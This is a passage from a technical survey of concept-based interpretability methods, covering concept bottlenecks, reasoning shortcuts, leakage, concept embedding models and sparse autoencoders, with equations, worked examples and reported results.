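People can use labels to specify which description they mean. *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) defines how the model's units should then relate to the factors that generated the data. The units are *aligned* if they meet two conditions. First, each unit depends on a single factor, so if that factor is fixed, changing the others does not change the unit. Second, the unit only rises, or only falls, as its factor increases. Several units may track the same factor. A unit that is high for very small and very large discs depends on size alone, but it fails the second condition, and "size" would be a misleading name for it.

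A GlanceNet has an encoder that produces concept values along with some unnamed values. A decoder rebuilds the image from all of them, while a linear predictor uses only the concept values. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{rebuild}} + L_{\text{task}} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid y)\big) + \gamma\, L_{\text{concept}}$$

Here $q(z \mid x)$ is the encoder's distribution over values for an image, and $p(z \mid y)$ is a bell-shaped target distribution for its class. The third term keeps these two distributions close, which is meant to encourage separate units. The last term uses concept labels, which may cover only some of the images.

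Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with ordinary bottlenecks on two artificial image collections and on photographs of celebrities, with concept labels for 1 to 100 per cent of the training images. To measure alignment, they fitted a linear model that predicts each factor from the units and checked how widely its weights were spread. GlanceNets were better aligned in 13 of 15 comparisons and similarly accurate in 14. Their lead in alignment was almost 8 points on the celebrity photographs with full labels.

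The artificial datasets are an easy test because they contain nearly every combination of factors, so a model can't use one factor as a proxy for another. For the celebrity photographs, Marconato and colleagues kept only ten attributes that ordinary bottlenecks could learn well.

Alignment also did little to reduce leakage. When models trained only on fours and fives had to tell odd digits from even ones, a GlanceNet leaked about as much as an ordinary bottleneck until Marconato and colleagues added a filter. The filter rejects images that are far from every known class or that the decoder reconstructs poorly. It rejected about 85 per cent of the test images, and the model answered those at random.

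### When training recovers the intended concepts

A model can get correct answers from wrong concepts even when its predictor is simple enough to read. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) describe a network that takes two handwritten digits and outputs whether their sum is odd. The intended concepts are the digits, but the network can represent every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 and still always answer correctly.

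Two maps describe a model. The map $\alpha$ goes from the true concepts to the learned ones, and $\beta$ goes from the learned concepts to the answer. The model has the *intended semantics* if $\alpha$ only reorders the concepts and renames their values, and $\beta$ undoes these changes before applying the correct rule. A model that fits the training data perfectly but lacks the intended semantics has learned a *joint reasoning shortcut*.

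Their main theorem gives four conditions that together rule out such shortcuts, so that every model that fits the data as well as possible has the intended semantics. The first two are demanding requirements on the data. The input must determine the true concepts, which fails when a wing is hidden in the photograph, and the true concepts must determine the answer, which fails when two species have identical attributes. Third, the predictor must not become more confident by spreading probability over two concept values that lead to different answers. Fourth, no model that assigns one definite value to each concept and answer may be a shortcut.

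The task determines whether shortcuts exist. Training a network to give the sum of two digits keeps the digits apart, because only two zeros make 0, only a zero and a one make 1, and so on. A bottleneck trained on sums without concept labels identified the digits with an F1 score of 0.99. When it was trained only to tell whether the sum was odd, this score fell to 0.09, though its answers still scored 0.90.

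To test the effect of labels, Bortolotti and colleagues then trained a bottleneck on pairs of two odd digits, two even digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. They tested it on pairs with the even digit first. In some runs they labelled the digits for the encoder, and in some they also trained the predictor on the true digits.

| Labels for the encoder | True digits for the predictor | Answers, familiar pairs (F1) | Answers, new pairs (F1) |
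|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| No | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes | No | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The near-zero scores are consistent with a shortcut in which the model subtracts the second digit's 0 or 1 from the first's. This gets all the training pairs right and all the new pairs wrong. Even with both kinds of supervision, the predictor scored only 0.69 on new pairs when given the true digits.

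Bortolotti and colleagues state that training with labels for all the concepts provably makes the encoder learn the intended concepts, but does not guarantee the right predictor when concepts are correlated. The guarantee for the encoder also requires training examples in which the concepts can be distinguished, such as a hooked-billed bird on bare rock.

### Measures beyond accuracy

Debole and colleagues treat concept accuracy as necessary but not sufficient, and also measure calibration and disentanglement. A model is calibrated if, for example, the concepts it predicts with 90 per cent probability are present 90 per cent of the time. Measures of disentanglement differ in how they handle correlated concepts.

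*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the *oracle impurity score* as a measure of how well each unit predicts each true concept. According to *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024), the score compares these results with how well the true concept values would predict the same concepts. A correlation already present in the data therefore doesn't count against a model.

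The *mutual information gap*, one of the measures that Locatello and colleagues tested, is the difference between the amounts of information that the two most informative units carry about a concept, divided by the concept's entropy. A score of 1 means that only one unit carries information about the concept.

The table shows these measures for the 1,000 photographs above. The "grass" unit always detects grass. The "hooked bill" unit either detects the bill perfectly, or outputs 0.95 when there is grass and 0.05 when there isn't.

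| Measure | Unit detects the bill | Unit detects grass |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 95% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Largest difference from the oracle | 0 | 0.05 |
| Mutual information gap | 0.29 | 0 |
| Change in value when the grass disappears | 0 | 0.90 |

Calibration does not detect the fault, and the oracle comparison barely does. The mutual information gap detects it, but it also scores the perfect units low, because grass carries information about the bill in this collection. Only the locality test in the last row clearly shows what the unit responds to.

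The *niche impurity score* from *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) is meant to detect information about a concept that is spread over many units. It measures how well the concept can be predicted without the units most closely related to it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Correlated concepts can raise the score even when every unit matches its label. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that, in the pairs of models it compared, the score appeared to fall as leakage rose, when it should rise.

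In the bird example, the simplest check uses only the 50 photographs that show the bill or the grass but not both. The bill detector is right on all of them and the grass detector on none. This check requires labels for both properties, and someone must first suspect that the unit is detecting grass. Because such labels are scarce, *Measuring What Matters* generates artificial datasets in which researchers choose the concepts and control the quality of the annotations.

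## Unlabelled channels beside the labelled concepts

A concept list often leaves out something the task needs. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) sorted photographs of celebrities into 256 classes, one for every combination of eight yes-or-no attributes, but used only six of the attributes as concepts. The right values for all six still leave four possible classes, so a predictor given only those values has to guess among them. In an ordinary bottleneck, information about the other two attributes can reach the predictor only if it is hidden inside the six concept values, but an unlabelled channel can carry it separately.

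Knab and colleagues mention two other remedies, a longer concept list and a more complex predictor, but both make the model harder to understand. A more complex predictor also can't recover information that is missing from its input.

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025), a jointly trained bottleneck with all 112 bird attributes identified the species correctly in 71.0 per cent of the photographs. With a random quarter of the attributes, its accuracy was 56.5 per cent, compared with 71.4 per cent for an ordinary network. Adding unlabelled units to the bottleneck raised accuracy to 72.1 per cent.

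### One vector for "present" and one for "absent"

A concept embedding model represents each concept by several numbers instead of one. An image network first turns the photograph into a vector $h$. For concept $i$, two small layers then compute one vector for the case that the concept is present and one for the case that it is absent:

$$\hat c_i^{+} = a(W_i^{+}h + b_i^{+}), \qquad \hat c_i^{-} = a(W_i^{-}h + b_i^{-})$$

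The function $a$ keeps positive values and shrinks negative ones. A scoring layer, shared by all concepts, uses both vectors to estimate the probability that the concept is present, and this probability sets the mixture:

$$\hat p_i = \sigma\big(W_s[\hat c_i^{+}, \hat c_i^{-}] + b_s\big), \qquad \hat c_i = \hat p_i\,\hat c_i^{+} + (1-\hat p_i)\,\hat c_i^{-}$$

A linear predictor receives the mixed vectors of all concepts, so with 16 numbers per concept, the bird model passes it 1,792 numbers instead of 112. Joint training minimises the task loss and a concept loss on the probabilities.

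Suppose that for a photograph of a hawk, the "present" vector for "hooked bill" is (2, 1), the "absent" vector is (0, 1), and the model assigns a probability of 0.25 to the bill being hooked. The concept's vector is the average of the two, weighted by that probability, which is (0.5, 1). If a person marks the bill as hooked, the probability becomes 1 and the vector becomes (2, 1). For a parrot, which also has a hooked bill, the "present" vector might be (2, 0). The first number then describes the bill, and the second distinguishes hawks from parrots. The second number is an unlabelled channel inside the concept's vector, and the correction does not change it.

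During training, the method randomly replaces each predicted probability with the true label a quarter of the time. If the true label is 1, the mixture is exactly the "present" vector, so the task gradient changes only that vector. This trains the predictor on the same kind of input it gets after a correction.

The 2022 paper compares four models with equally large image networks. The usual bottleneck here passes on probabilities.

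| Task | Ordinary network | Usual bottleneck | Bottleneck with unlabelled units | Concept embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is exactly one of two concepts present? | 99.3% | 51.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Do two arrows point roughly the same way? | 97.6% | 48.2% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| Bird species | 73.4% | 73.0% | 70.7% | 77.1% |
| Celebrity classes | 26.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% | 30.6% |

In the first row, the two labels fully determine the answer, but a linear predictor cannot compute "exactly one" from two numbers. The larger models solve this because the encoder can compute the answer and write it into the extra numbers, so the gain does not come from filling in missing concepts.

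In the second task, the concepts indicate which side of a fixed line each arrow lies on. Two arrows on the same side are less than 90 degrees apart three quarters of the time, so a more flexible predictor could reach 75 per cent from the correct labels alone. The remaining 22 points must come from information that the concepts don't contain.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tested whether the vectors match their concepts, by grouping photographs with similar vectors for a concept and checking whether the photographs in each group had the same label for it. On birds, concept embeddings scored 86 out of 100 and the usual bottleneck 81, but an ordinary network trained without concept labels scored 82. All birds of a species get the same attribute labels, so a layer that groups birds by species does well on this test.

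The score also doesn't penalise extra information, and the vectors seem to hold a lot of it. Photographs with similar vectors for "has white wings" often showed the same type of bird. In the 2022 study, linear probes on the vectors of a model trained on only 28 attributes predicted the other 84 with 94.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.8 per cent for a model with unlabelled units. The paper presents this as an advantage of concept embeddings, but it is equally evidence that the vectors carry information about attributes other than the ones they are named after, although high accuracy is easy to reach when most attributes are absent.

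### What corrections do to the two designs

On the bird task, the bottleneck with unlabelled units had 1,680 of them and 112 labelled ones. It was accurate, but correcting its concepts barely changed its accuracy, and it was less accurate than the usual bottleneck once a program had corrected several concepts. Corrections changed the accuracy of concept embedding models much more, especially when their training had included random corrections. On the celebrity task, these models were much more accurate after corrections than the usual bottlenecks. On the bird task, where the attributes are sufficient to predict the class, an independently trained bottleneck tended to gain more from corrections.

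The program also entered deliberately wrong values. The first few errors reduced the accuracy of concept embedding models only a little, but reduced that of the usual bottlenecks more. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the vector for the wrong state still contains useful information about the answer. This protects users who enter a wrong value by mistake, but it also means that the answer depends less on whether the concept is present than the concept's name implies.

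### Leakage poisoning

In 2025, the same group found a problem with corrections on unfamiliar images. In an ordinary bottleneck, a correction replaces the concept's value with a fixed number. Once every concept has been corrected, the predictor's input no longer depends on the image, so noise in the image can no longer affect the prediction. But in a concept embedding model, the correction selects a vector that the encoder still computes from the image. If the image is noisy, this vector may be unlike any the predictor was trained on.

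Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this *leakage poisoning*. When they added random specks to test photographs, concept embedding models remained much less accurate than on clean photographs, even after they corrected all the concepts. Models with separate unlabelled units had the same problem. They propose as a minimum standard that a model with some concepts corrected should be at least as accurate as the best predictor that uses only those concepts.

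Its repair, MixCEM, splits each vector into a fixed part $\bar c_i^{\pm}$, which is the same for all images, and a part $r_i^{\pm}(x)$ computed from the image:

$$c_i^{\pm} = \bar c_i^{\pm} + \big(1 - H(\hat p_i)\big)\, r_i^{\pm}(x)$$

$H$ is the entropy of the concept prediction in bits. At a probability of 0.95, the entropy is 0.29, so 71 per cent of the image-dependent part remains. At 0.6, only 3 per cent remains. The encoder tends to be less certain about noisy images, so a correction adds little more than the fixed vector. Another loss term trains the predictor to predict from the fixed vectors and true labels alone, and training randomly drops some image-dependent parts so that the predictor learns to work without them.

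With a quarter of the bird attributes, MixCEM was about as accurate as the older model on clean photographs (74.5 and 74.4 per cent). With noise in 5 per cent of the pixels and no corrections, both lost most of their accuracy, with MixCEM falling to 29.7 per cent and the older model to 24.1 per cent. MixCEM's main benefit came with corrections, which usually brought it close to or above the minimum standard. It fell short on the small images of CIFAR-10 and briefly on the celebrity photographs, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute to errors in the concept labels.

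The gate works only if the encoder's confidence is low when its predictions are likely to be wrong. An encoder that has learned to detect grass instead of hooked bills may make wrong predictions with high confidence, and the gate then lets through most of the image-dependent part. The noise can also hide a concept from the expert, who then can't correct it.

### A second predictor beside the concepts

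Some models keep the concept values as single numbers and put the missing information in a separate path. The residual version of the post-hoc bottleneck adds a second predictor, which uses the original network's activations $h$ directly. If $W_c$ computes the concept values, $W_f$ turns them into class scores and $R$ is the second predictor, the total is

$$\hat y = W_f W_c h + R h$$

In the comparison by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, the post-hoc bottleneck scored 48.9 per cent with a quarter of the bird attributes, though results varied widely between runs. The residual version scored 70.7 per cent. In both versions, the concept values ranked photographs with an attribute above those without it only about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

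Poor concepts need not reduce accuracy, because training can set $R = W^* - W_f W_c$, where $W^*$ is the best linear classifier on $h$. The total is then $W^* h$ for any choice of concepts, including random ones. Fixing $W_f$ before training $R$ lets the first predictor fit what it can from the concepts, but the second predictor may still compensate for errors in them. Suppose "hooked bill" has a weight of 3 and the encoder gives it a value of only 0.2 for a certain kind of hawk. The second predictor can learn to add the missing 2.4 to the hawk score. If a person then corrects the value to 1, the score rises by another 2.4 and is too high.

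### Right angles do not separate information

One response is to keep information about the labelled concepts out of the unlabelled channel. Madsen and colleagues describe concept bottleneck generative models, by Ismail and colleagues (2024), which generate output from known concepts and an unlabelled vector for everything else. An orthogonality loss pushes the unlabelled vectors towards right angles with the concept vectors, so that the two hold different information.

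A right angle doesn't guarantee this. If $c$ is 1 for a hooked bill and −1 otherwise, the vectors $(c, 0)$ and $(0, c)$ are at right angles for every photograph, although the second is a copy of the first in another position. A stricter loss could require the labelled and unlabelled values to be uncorrelated across photographs, but as with concept whitening, they could still depend on each other:

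| Photograph | Hooked bill, $c$ | Unlabelled value, $u$ | Size of $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| hooked bill, grass | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| hooked bill, no grass | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| other bill, grass | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| other bill, no grass | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Both columns average zero and their dot product is $2 - 2 - 1 + 1 = 0$, so they are uncorrelated and, as vectors, at right angles. Yet the size of $u$ determines the bill exactly, since $c = 2|u| - 3$. A linear predictor can't use this relationship, but a network needs only two units that replace negative values with zero, because $|u| = \max(0, u) + \max(0, -u)$. An image generator has many such units after its concept layer. Some text generators are trained with a stronger method, which penalises them when a classifier can recover the concepts from the unlabelled part.

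Even completely separating the unlabelled channel from the labelled concepts would not ensure that the later layers use the concepts, because they can rely on the unlabelled channel alone if it contains enough information for the task.

### Clinical phrases that changed nothing

A model of pain in sheep did almost exactly that. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, used 484 photographs of sheep faces and twelve phrases based on a clinical pain scale, such as one for ears rotated backward. Their model compared each eye, ear and nose with the four phrases for that part of the face. It added a weighted mixture of the phrase vectors, $u_i$, to the region's own image vector, $h_i$:

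$$z_i = h_i + \gamma_i \odot u_i$$

The gate $\gamma_i$ multiplies each entry of $u_i$ by a number between 0 and 1. Training could have pushed these numbers toward 0 if the phrases were useless, but they averaged 0.41. The model's attention weights, which show how much each phrase contributes to the mixture, also looked orderly.

Removing a phrase changed the score of the predicted pain level by only about 0.0001, while the scores ranged roughly from 1 to 10. The most influential phrase matched the predicted pain level in 28 of 86 regions. The weights on the four phrases were all close to one quarter, so the model added nearly the same vector to every photograph. Leaving the gate open did no harm, and the image vectors already contained enough information for the task.

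Removing phrases one at a time can miss an effect if the remaining phrases are good substitutes. But Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán also trained a model without any phrases, and it agreed slightly better with the correct pain levels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.595 against 0.578). Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

The new model has no direct path. It scores each region against eight named states, such as "ear flat" or "eye partly closed", and a linear layer predicts the pain level from those eight scores alone, so the concepts affect the answer by construction. Agreement fell to 0.524, compared with 0.609 for a plain image model, although results varied enough between test runs to make the exact size of the drop uncertain.

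### Testing for idle concepts

A model can have perfect concept accuracy and task accuracy even if the concepts barely affect its predictions. For example, suppose two models recognise hawks from a concept value $c$ for "hooked bill" and an unlabelled value $u$. In ordinary photographs, both values are 1 for hawks and −1 for other birds. One model computes the score $3c + u$ and the other computes $0.1c + 3.9u$, and each predicts "hawk" when its score is positive.

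| Test on a photograph of a hawk | $3c + u$ | $0.1c + 3.9u$ |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 4 |
| Set the concept to "absent" | −2 | 3.8 |
| Set the unlabelled value to its average, 0 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Take the unlabelled value from another kind of bird | 2 | −3.8 |

The most direct way to test whether a model's output depends on a labelled concept is to change the concept's value. Deliberately wrong values are useful because they hardly change the output if the concepts are unused. When a model has many related concepts, it is safer to change them all at once, since others may carry the same information as any one of them.

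Removing the unlabelled value requires more care. The second model's score drops to 0.1, which still counts as "hawk", so its accuracy would stay at 100 per cent. But its probability falls from 98 to 52 per cent, which shows that it relied on the unlabelled value. A model can also fail this test because it was never trained without the unlabelled part. MixCEM reduces that risk by randomly dropping this part during training, and swapping unlabelled values between photographs avoids artificial values altogether.

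None of these tests checks whether each score measures the concept it is named after. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán retrained their bottleneck without labels for the eight states. The predictor still depended entirely on the eight scores, and agreement on pain was almost unchanged at 0.528, but the share of regions with the right state fell from 80 to 11 per cent. Even the model trained with labels got one concept wrong. The most severe nose state occurs only once in the collection, but the model assigned it to six of the eleven noses in a sample of twelve test images. Annotators had marked all six as relaxed, and the model used the "severe" score as evidence that the sheep was not in pain.

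## Sparsity in concept layers

The sheep model passes eight scores to its predictor, few enough for a person to read. Bottlenecks with automatically chosen concepts often have thousands of scores, too many for anyone to check for every photograph. Sparsity can reduce the number to check in two ways. A sparse predictor gives each class non-zero weights on only a few concepts, and a sparse concept layer has only a few non-zero values for each input.

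A model that uses few concepts for each class can still use many for a single photograph. In *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) counted the concepts that affect the scores for a single photograph, meaning those with a non-zero value and a non-zero weight for at least one class. They tested VLG-CBM on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. VLG-CBM used only five concepts per class, but about 3,000 of its 4,300 concepts affected the scores for an average photograph. Five non-zero weights for each of 1,000 classes add up to 5,000, which is enough to cover most of the concepts.

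### Few concepts per class

Label-free CBM, VLG-CBM and the models by Schrodi and colleagues all train the linear predictor with an elastic-net penalty on its weights:

$$\min_{W,b}\ \sum_i L_Y\big(W\hat c^{(i)} + b,\ y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda\Big[\alpha \sum_{k,j}|W_{kj}| + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_{k,j} W_{kj}^2\Big]$$

Here $W_{kj}$ is the weight of concept $j$ for class $k$. The absolute values produce the zeros. Suppose the task loss for one weight is $\tfrac12(w-0.3)^2$, which is lowest at 0.3. Adding $0.5|w|$ moves the minimum to exactly 0, but adding $0.5 \times \tfrac12 w^2$ only moves it to 0.2. The squares help split weight evenly between near-duplicate concepts. Weights of 1 and 1 on two such concepts have the same absolute sum as weights of 2 and 0 but a smaller sum of squares, so the result depends less on chance. Schrodi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.99, so the penalty is almost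 entirely on absolute values.

In *VLG-CBM* (2024), Srivastava, Yan and Weng proposed the Number of Effective Concepts (NEC) as a standard for comparing such predictors. It is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j} \mathbf 1[W_{kj} \neq 0]$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. Comparing the accuracy of two models with different NECs can be misleading, because a predictor that can use enough concepts does well even with random ones, as Tapli and colleagues found. But if an image vector has 512 entries, five random directions capture on average only about 1 per cent of the squared length of the direction a class needs ($5/512$). Training can pick the best five from a long list, so the real share is higher, but the names matter much more at five concepts per class than at 500.

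A low NEC does not rule out leakage. If each class had one concept unit that detected that class, NEC would be 1 and accuracy could be perfect. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports a milder form of this problem in VLG-CBM, whose automatic concept labels depend on the class of the image. That paper controls leakage with the Number of Contributing Concepts, a generalisation of NEC.

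### Few concepts per photograph

Learned gates can select which concepts to use for each input. Each gate multiplies a concept's value by 0 or 1, and training penalizes open gates. JumpReLU gates use a learned threshold for each concept, setting values below it to zero and leaving the rest unchanged. Top-$k$ selection instead keeps the $k$ highest values, so the number of concepts is fixed in advance.

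Matching pursuit picks concepts one at a time and, after each choice, checks what remains to be explained. Suppose a photograph has the vector (4, 1, 0), and each of three concepts has a direction of length 1. A concept's score is the dot product of its direction with the photograph's vector.

| Concept | Direction | First score | Score after removing "hooked bill" |
|---|---|---|---|
| hooked bill | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 |
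| curved beak | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 3.2 | 0 |
| grass | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Top-2 selection and gates with a threshold of 2 both keep "hooked bill" and "curved beak". Matching pursuit also picks "hooked bill" first, but then subtracts 4 times its direction from the vector. The remainder is (0, 1, 0), so it picks "grass" second, and these two concepts rebuild the vector exactly. *Orthogonal* matching pursuit also refits the weights of all chosen concepts after each step, which matters when their directions overlap.

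The drawback is that "curved beak" ends up at zero for a bird that has one. After matching pursuit, a zero can mean that the concept was redundant, so it does not reliably show that the concept is absent.

Schrodi and colleagues compared gates with top-$k$ selection. They factorised the activations of a trained image network to find concept directions without labels, and used the cosine between an image's activation vector and each direction as that concept's value. The table shows accuracy and the average share of concepts that affected a prediction.

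| Model | ImageNet, concepts used | ImageNet, accuracy | Birds, concepts used | Birds, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | 80.9% | – | 76.7% |
| Label-free CBM | 93.7% | 78.1% | 99.95% | 74.4% |
| VLG-CBM | 70.2% | 78.8% | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Discovered concepts, no selection | 100% | 79.8% | 100% | 75.2% |
| With on-off gates (Panousis and colleagues) | 66.5% | 77.4% | 100% | 74.9% |
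| With JumpReLU | 1.4% | 79.5% | 31.2% | 74.6% |
| With top-$k$ | 1.4% | 79.3% | 32.1% | 75.0% |

On ImageNet, top-$k$ selection reduced the list from 3,000 concepts to 42 and lowered accuracy by half a point. Most of the older on-off gates stayed open. However, the count includes every nonzero value, no matter how small. Cosines are almost never exactly zero, so the figures for models without selection include many concepts that hardly matter.

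Schrodi and colleagues also replaced the discovered concepts with random ones. As $k$ became smaller, accuracy fell quickly with the random concepts but stayed high with the discovered ones. This supports the argument for comparing models at equal, small counts. It also shows that the discovered directions are useful to the network, but they have no names, so people have to interpret them from image crops.

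### Sparse autoencoders as concept layers

A sparse autoencoder also finds directions without labels, and it selects a few of them for each input. For an activation vector $v$ it computes

$$z = \sigma\big(E(v-b)\big), \qquad \hat v = Dz + b$$

and training minimises

$$\|v-\hat v\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The encoder $E$ produces many more numbers than $v$ has, and $\sigma$ sets the negative ones to zero. Each column of the decoder $D$ is the direction that one unit adds to the rebuilt vector. The loss combines a reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, as in SPINE, but the penalty here is the sum of absolute values. Many versions drop the penalty and use a $\sigma$ that keeps only the $k$ highest values. Unlike in matching pursuit, the encoder selects all the active units in one step, and the directions are also learned during training.

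Discover-then-Name, by Rao and colleagues, uses the hidden layer of an autoencoder trained on CLIP's image features as its concept bottleneck. They name each unit with the word whose CLIP text vector is closest to the unit's decoder column, then freeze the units and train a linear predictor on the units' values.

Each unit gets its name only after training, so the name cannot influence the unit. The name is the closest available word, even if that word is a poor match. It also describes what the unit adds to the rebuilt vector, but the encoder determines which photographs activate the unit, so the name may not fit those photographs.

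### Adding missing concepts

*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) tested how useful such units are. The autoencoder had 65,536 units and reconstructed activations of 1,024 numbers from a CLIP image encoder. To measure interpretability, the researchers compared each unit's activations on many photographs with CLIP's scores for a list of concept names. They named each unit after the concept that matched best and used the strength of that match as the unit's interpretability score.

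For steerability, they used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They showed it a white image, asked for a one-word description, and set one unit to a high value. The score is the similarity in meaning between LLaVA's answer and the unit's name. They then divided the units at the average of each score:

| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 36.3% | 25.0% |
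| High interpretability | 19.9% | 18.8% |

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that most units are of little use for explanation or control. But the table counts any above-average score as "high", so it cannot show how many units are good enough for a given purpose. It does show that 49 per cent of the units with high interpretability also have high steerability, compared with 41 per cent of the others. A clear name is therefore only weak evidence that raising the unit will produce what it names.

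Many concepts also had no unit. The autoencoder covered 96 per cent of a list of 1,197 visual concepts, but only 73 per cent of a list of 4,729 concepts written for ImageNet, although it had been trained on ImageNet photographs. Each unit gets only one name, so near-synonyms may account for some of the missing concepts.

Their remedy, CB-SAE, keeps the 30,000 units with the highest combined scores and adds one new unit for each requested concept that the remaining units don't cover. The old units stay frozen while the new ones train on three goals:

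- The new units should help to rebuild the activations, with only the five most active ones contributing.
- Their values should match CLIP's scores for the concept names. This goal adjusts only the encoder.
- When the rebuilt vector goes through the concept encoder again, the result should still match CLIP's scores. This goal adjusts only the decoder, and it is meant to make changes to a concept survive in the rebuilt vector.

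Across three models, including an image generator, interpretability rose by 32.1 per cent on average and steerability by 14.5 per cent. The results for one LLaVA model show where the gains came from:

| Units | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| All original units | 0.154 | 0.203 |
| Discarded | 0.084 | 0.162 |
| Kept | 0.238 | 0.252 |
| Added for concepts | 0.323 | 0.219 |
| Kept and added together | 0.244 | 0.250 |

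Most of the improvement comes from discarding units. Removing the lowest-scoring units raises the average score even if nothing else changes, and the kept units alone do almost as well as the complete model. The concept units have the clearest meanings, although CLIP models supplied both their training targets and the test. They are slightly worse for steering than the kept units. Their main advantage is that a user can request a concept the autoencoder didn't find.

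### Reserving units for labels

In *AlignSAE* (2025), Yang, Guo and colleagues used labels known to be correct. They wrote questions about 1,000 invented people and fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 to answer them. Each question concerned one of six facts, such as birth city or employer. They then froze the model and trained an autoencoder on its activations, with six reserved units and 10,000 free ones.

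The first stage of training uses no labels. The second stage adds three losses that activate the reserved unit for the relevant fact, reduce correlations between reserved and free units, and train a separate layer to predict the answer from the reserved units alone. In a middle layer, the correct reserved unit was the most active one for every test question with familiar wording and for 91 per cent of those with new wording.

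To test whether they could control GPT-2's answers, they added the direction of a different reserved unit to its activations. They counted a swap as successful only if GPT-2 then gave the correct answer for the same person and the other fact, such as her university instead of her birth date. The success rate was 54 per cent at a strength of 1, 85 per cent at 2 and 23 per cent at 10. The abstract gives 94.8 per cent. At a strength of 2, three quarters of the failed swaps still produced the right kind of answer, such as the wrong university.

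Without the loss that reduces correlations, the reserved units still identified the fact in 69 per cent of questions with new wording, but at most 5 per cent of swaps succeeded. Yang and colleagues attribute the failed swaps to concept information in the free units. The loss made a large difference here, though it doesn't guarantee separation. The task is simpler than most uses of language, because each question concerns exactly one of the labelled facts.

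Other methods use labels at different stages. *CASL* (2026) trains an autoencoder on an image generator without labels, then learns which combinations of units match labelled concepts. The labels therefore cannot repair a unit that mixes two ideas. *Concept-SAE* (2025) supervises part of the autoencoder directly, training it to indicate whether and where a concept appears in the image. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) defines the sparse concept structure in advance, so it needs no sparsity penalty, and trains a decoder without an encoder. The paper applies this method to the vectors that represent prompts in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, to recombine concepts in new ways.

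### Supervised and discovered concepts as cones

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, describe bottlenecks and sparse autoencoders in the same terms. Both have a list of concept directions $d_1, \dots, d_c$ and give each a value that is zero or positive. The vectors one can build in this way form a cone:

$$\mathcal C = \Big\{\sum_i \alpha_i d_i \ :\ \alpha_i \ge 0\Big\}$$

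In two dimensions, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) generate a cone containing every point with no negative coordinates. If an autoencoder has found the concepts that people care about, its cone should contain the directions of a bottleneck trained on labels, and it should need only a few units to build each one. The *coverage* score is the share of the squared length of the bottleneck's directions that the autoencoder can rebuild this way.

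Rocchi and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with untrained ones, which had random directions, on predictability and alignment. Predictability is the share of the variation in the bottleneck's concept values that a linear model can predict from the autoencoder's units. Alignment averages how closely each unit matches a single concept in direction and activity.

| Autoencoder | Coverage | Predictability | Alignment |
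|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (ResNet-50), trained | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| Birds (ResNet-50), untrained | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet (DINOv2), trained | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet (DINOv2), untrained | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The untrained autoencoders get by far the best coverage scores. Their random directions point everywhere, so they generate a wide cone, which contains more concepts. For example, nonnegative combinations of the four directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) fill the entire plane, so these directions would get full coverage for any set of concepts in it. Rocchi and colleagues therefore insist on using the scores together.

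Another possible reason for the low coverage after training is that a bottleneck uses its directions to read concepts from the activations, whereas an autoencoder uses its directions to rebuild the activations. Suppose a hooked bill adds (1, 0) to the activations and grass adds (0.8, 0.6). To read each concept without interference from the other, a linear layer needs the directions (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67), which both lie outside the cone of the first pair. Even an autoencoder that had found both concepts exactly would have a coverage of only 0.36.

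More units and more active units per image improved coverage and predictability but made individual units match single concepts less well. Rocchi and colleagues found the best compromise at about twice as many units as the activations have dimensions, compared with 64 times as many in the autoencoder that Kulkarni and colleagues started from. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, also report that larger autoencoders can agree less well with human concepts. They match groups of units to human-labelled concepts, then change an attribute and check whether the matching units respond. Of the measures they tested, only their own reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

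### How few concepts are enough

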